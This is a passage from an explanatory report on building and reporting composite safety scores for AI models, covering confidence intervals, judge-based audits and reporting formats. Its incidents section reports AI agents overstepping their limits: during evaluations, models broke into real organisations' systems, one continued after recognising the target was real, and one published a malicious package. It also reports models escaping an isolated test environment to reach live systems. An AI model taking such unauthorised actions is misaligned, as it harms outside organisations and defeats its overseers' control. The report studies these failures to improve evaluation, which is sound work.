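They estimate this with a *paired bootstrap*. A program resamples the test cases with replacement 2,000 times and recomputes every metric on each sample. The results show how much each metric varies and how far the metrics vary together.

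From these estimates, Sokolov and colleagues build a *confidence region*, a set of combinations of true values that are compatible with the measurements. For three metrics at 95% confidence, it contains every θ for which

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ 7.81

Here θ̂ is the list of measured values, θ is a possible list of true values, and Σ is the covariance matrix from the bootstrap. The region is an ellipsoid. If the metrics tend to be too high or too low together, the ellipsoid stretches in the direction where they all rise or fall together, which is also the direction that changes an average most.

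The same information gives an interval for the composite. If p metrics contribute equally to its error and have a mean correlation of ρ, the interval is √(1 + (p − 1)ρ) times as wide as it would be if the metrics were independent. With four metrics and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.38 times as wide. A negative correlation makes it narrower.

In one demonstration, Sokolov and colleagues simulated an AI agent with one check before each action and one after. They multiplied the two checks' scores to get 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the checks as independent gave an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% narrower. In a second demonstration, with two credit-scoring programs tested on the same 300 cases, assuming independence made the interval 24% too narrow.

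A small difference in interval width can change a decision. Under their rule, a score passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise "undecided". With a threshold of 0.77, the simulated agent would pass under the independence assumption but be undecided once the correlation is included. An "undecided" result gives a developer with a noisy test a reason to collect more data instead of claiming a pass.

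This work did not test the method on language models. In some of the other composites, assuming independence changed the interval's width by only a few percent, sometimes making it too wide. The method is also unreliable when the composite is the minimum and several metrics tie for lowest, as B's four scores of 75 do.

A confidence interval also does not account for uncertainty from the choice of test. When Sokolov and colleagues changed the kind of disturbance in their robustness test, every composite they recomputed for the simulated agent rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the full width of its interval. An evaluator who reports only the interval would greatly understate how much another reasonable evaluator's result might differ.

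### Validation where no labelled benchmark exists

Evaluators normally check a scoring method against cases with agreed right answers. For many languages and public services, nobody has compiled such cases. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute and tests it on a set of Norwegian scenarios.

In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the conversation. The judge assigns one of five severity levels, which the tool converts to a score from 0 to 100. Without right answers to compare with, Gautam and colleagues require three things of the score:

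- It must separate models that are known to differ. They paired each normal model with a copy whose refusals had been disabled. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the normal model outscored a random run of its copy at least 89% of the time.
- It must depend mainly on the model under test. That model accounted for 52% of the variance that the other two roles left unexplained, compared with 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. Each share has a different base, so they needn't add up to 100%.
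- It must be stable. For normal models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run score. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points.

Passing these checks shows that the score depends more on the model than on chance or the measuring tool. People who know Norwegian public services still need to judge whether the scenarios represent those services. The first check disables a model's refusals, which makes a large and obvious difference, so a score could pass it and still miss subtler faults.

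The choice of judge and auditor can invalidate the test. The smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the failures that a leading model rated serious, while the two larger local judges did so for only about 10%. With a very strong auditor, even the safe models scored so badly that the differences between them disappeared. A report should therefore name both models, and others should be able to rerun the test with a different judge or auditor.

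### Comparing headlines with the incidents of July 2026

A composite is more convincing if it correlates with a measure outside it. The OECD gives the example of an index of technological achievement that explains 47% of the variation in income per person among member countries. Norway's oil makes it far richer than its index score would predict. Before making this comparison, the evaluator must remove the outside measure from the index, or they will partly be comparing the index with itself.

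For everyday harms, the outside measure could be the rate of errors or complaints in use. There is no such record for catastrophes. If ten models each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be 99%. At 5% each, it would still be 60%. A period without catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that a "very low" rating was right, and evaluators have to learn from lesser incidents.

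Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during testing. The company found that this had happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

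| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
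| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

In June, Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5 to be "very low". The break-ins were serious but fell far short of catastrophic harm, so they do not by themselves refute that verdict. They do weaken the kind of argument behind it, because Anthropic's "very low" verdicts had relied partly on its audits being likely to reveal dangerous tendencies. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

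An incident can raise a risk estimate without refuting the verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is 90% sure its audits are sound. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if the audits are sound and 2% if they are not, which gives 0.29% overall. Then an incident occurs that is five times as likely if the audits are unsound. The developer's confidence in the audits should fall to 64%, and its overall estimate should rise to about 0.8%. The risk might still be described as "very low" even though the estimate has nearly tripled.

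Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Fortune (2026) reported them that way the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company later added two alignment problems to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

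The second explanation fits the evidence better. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, which a wrong setting doesn't explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a UK AISI test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

All these models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins it found. This is relevant to customers but addresses only part of the concern, because the company considers its own internal use a more likely source of catastrophe.

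Anthropic changed its verdict to "low" in August. It added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task that has no legitimate solution. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

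The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, tests a different kind of headline, one about what a model can do. In July, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the platform's live systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity capability, and an intrusion like this is broadly what one would expect from models at that level. One escape and one break-in don't establish a Critical rating, since its definition refers to flaws in many hardened systems.

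So the attack doesn't contradict the capability level, because the level does not indicate whether models will attack outsiders without being asked, or whether a test environment will contain them. The judgement "High, with sufficient safeguards" also didn't cover OpenAI's own tests, because the company's framework requires safeguards for a High model only before release.

OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and testing run. It widened the monitoring and kept many of Astra's workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

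These cases also show why a lack of reported incidents is weak support for a favourable verdict. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. A reader should therefore ask who was looking for incidents before counting their absence in a model's favour.

### One headline or a table of results

People who build composite indicators have argued for decades about whether to reduce a set of indicators to a single bottom line. The OECD manual calls those who want one "aggregators" and those who would stop once they had a good set of indicators "non-aggregators".

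The aggregators' best argument is that someone has to combine the results anyway. A release committee has to decide whether to launch a model, and a buyer has to choose which one to buy. If the evaluator publishes only a table, each reader will combine the rows using weights that nobody else can inspect. A published formula at least lets critics show that A's lead depends on one percentage point. Aggregators also argue that a single figure attracts attention, which puts pressure on whoever scores badly.

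Non-aggregators reply that readers have different needs, so one set of weights cannot suit them all. The Norwegian trial by Gautam and colleagues supports this view. It compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes. Borealis had the higher average at every size, although its lead at the smallest was within the noise. At the largest size, it led by 6.0 points and had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%). But in the scenarios about language, it had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes, including the largest. An agency whose work resembles those scenarios could reasonably choose the model with the lower average. A ranking would also not show that the best model averaged only 43.7 out of 100.

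Non-aggregators can also argue that some failures are different in kind. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) rejects a single safety scale for robots and proposes seven dimensions, such as recovery from failure and how quickly a person can take over. For example, a robot may open a door without permission and then finish its task. Averaging the success with the violation would hide the violation, which the building's owner needs to know about.

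The aggregators have a fair answer to part of this. A table also involves choices about which rows to include and which to put first, and long tables go unread. The policy staff Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail and wanted clear conclusions. A 1992 United Nations report, quoted in the OECD manual, described the complaint that composites rest on poor data as "an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index".

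The choice between a headline verdict and a table of results depends on whether there is one decision to report. A developer that releases a model has already judged its overall risk, and publishing only a table would hide that judgement. The developer should state its verdict and show the results beside it. A website that compares models for thousands of different buyers has no single decision to summarise, so a table serves those buyers better, perhaps with weights they can set themselves.

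If one model does at least as well as another on every indicator, no set of weights can rank it lower, so the two sides need not disagree. None of A, B and C does at least as well as another on every indicator, which is why changing the weights can so easily change their order.

### A reporting format

*Evaluation Cards* presents a system that gathers published results and reports them without grades or pass marks. For each result, it flags whether outsiders could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others. Readers can choose a plain-language summary or a research view that shows the settings and missing fields, and both draw on the same record.

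In the corpus that Reuel and colleagues analysed, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

Those ideas and the checks above together give a six-part format. The table shows it filled in for model A, with some further invented details.

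| Part | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Claim | Highest equal-weight average of three models. No claim that A is safe enough for any particular use |
| Configuration | Version of 1 October, default instructions, no tools, outside filter tested separately. Tests run by the developer |
| Separate results | Refuses harmful requests 95, answers harmless requests 90, resists prompt injection 90, safeguard strength 30 |
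| Uncertainty | Standard error of 2 points per score. 57% chance that A really leads. C leads if safeguards get a weight of 0.26 to 0.35, and B above that |
| Gaps | No tests in languages other than English, with tools, or against attackers who adapt |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change to the model, filter or tools, or any unauthorised action on a real system |

A reader would learn from the first row alone that the claim is comparative, and would see the 30 in the third.

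Evaluators leave the configuration row incomplete more often than any other row. *ReproEvalCard* (2026), a proposed standard for systems built from several language-model steps, reports an audit of 55 research papers. In 75% of them, the researchers had not recorded how they controlled randomness, and in 61% they had not published the intermediate steps. For agents, the time and spending limits matter too, because a model that fails in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours.

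This row should also name who ran the tests. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal from *Evaluation Cards*, treats accountability as one of three main problems in evaluation reports, along with reproducibility and accessibility. In the *Evaluation Cards* corpus, developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. On 180 pairings that both had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

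The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* has good wording for the gaps row. It advises officials to write that the corpus contains no reported safety evaluations for a model, if that is the case. It also warns them not to treat a missing value as a low score or to call any model "the safest".

Statistics about reporting also need a date. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a later page from the project, puts the share of results with at least one undisclosed setting at 78%, compared with 96.5% in the June paper. The corpus had grown from about 102,000 results to more than 134,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and the newer figure counts only settings that apply to each result. The fall therefore doesn't show that developers had become more open.

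The expiry row is based on the certificates that laboratories issue for calibrated instruments. Sokolov and colleagues propose a signed certificate that records the score, its interval, the method and a recalibration date, which is 90 days after issue in their example. A date alone is not enough when the developer keeps learning about the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which gives a verdict of "very low" alignment risk, is dated 24 July 2026, the day the company identified the three break-ins. A 90-day certificate issued that day would have stayed valid until 22 October, even though Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in August.
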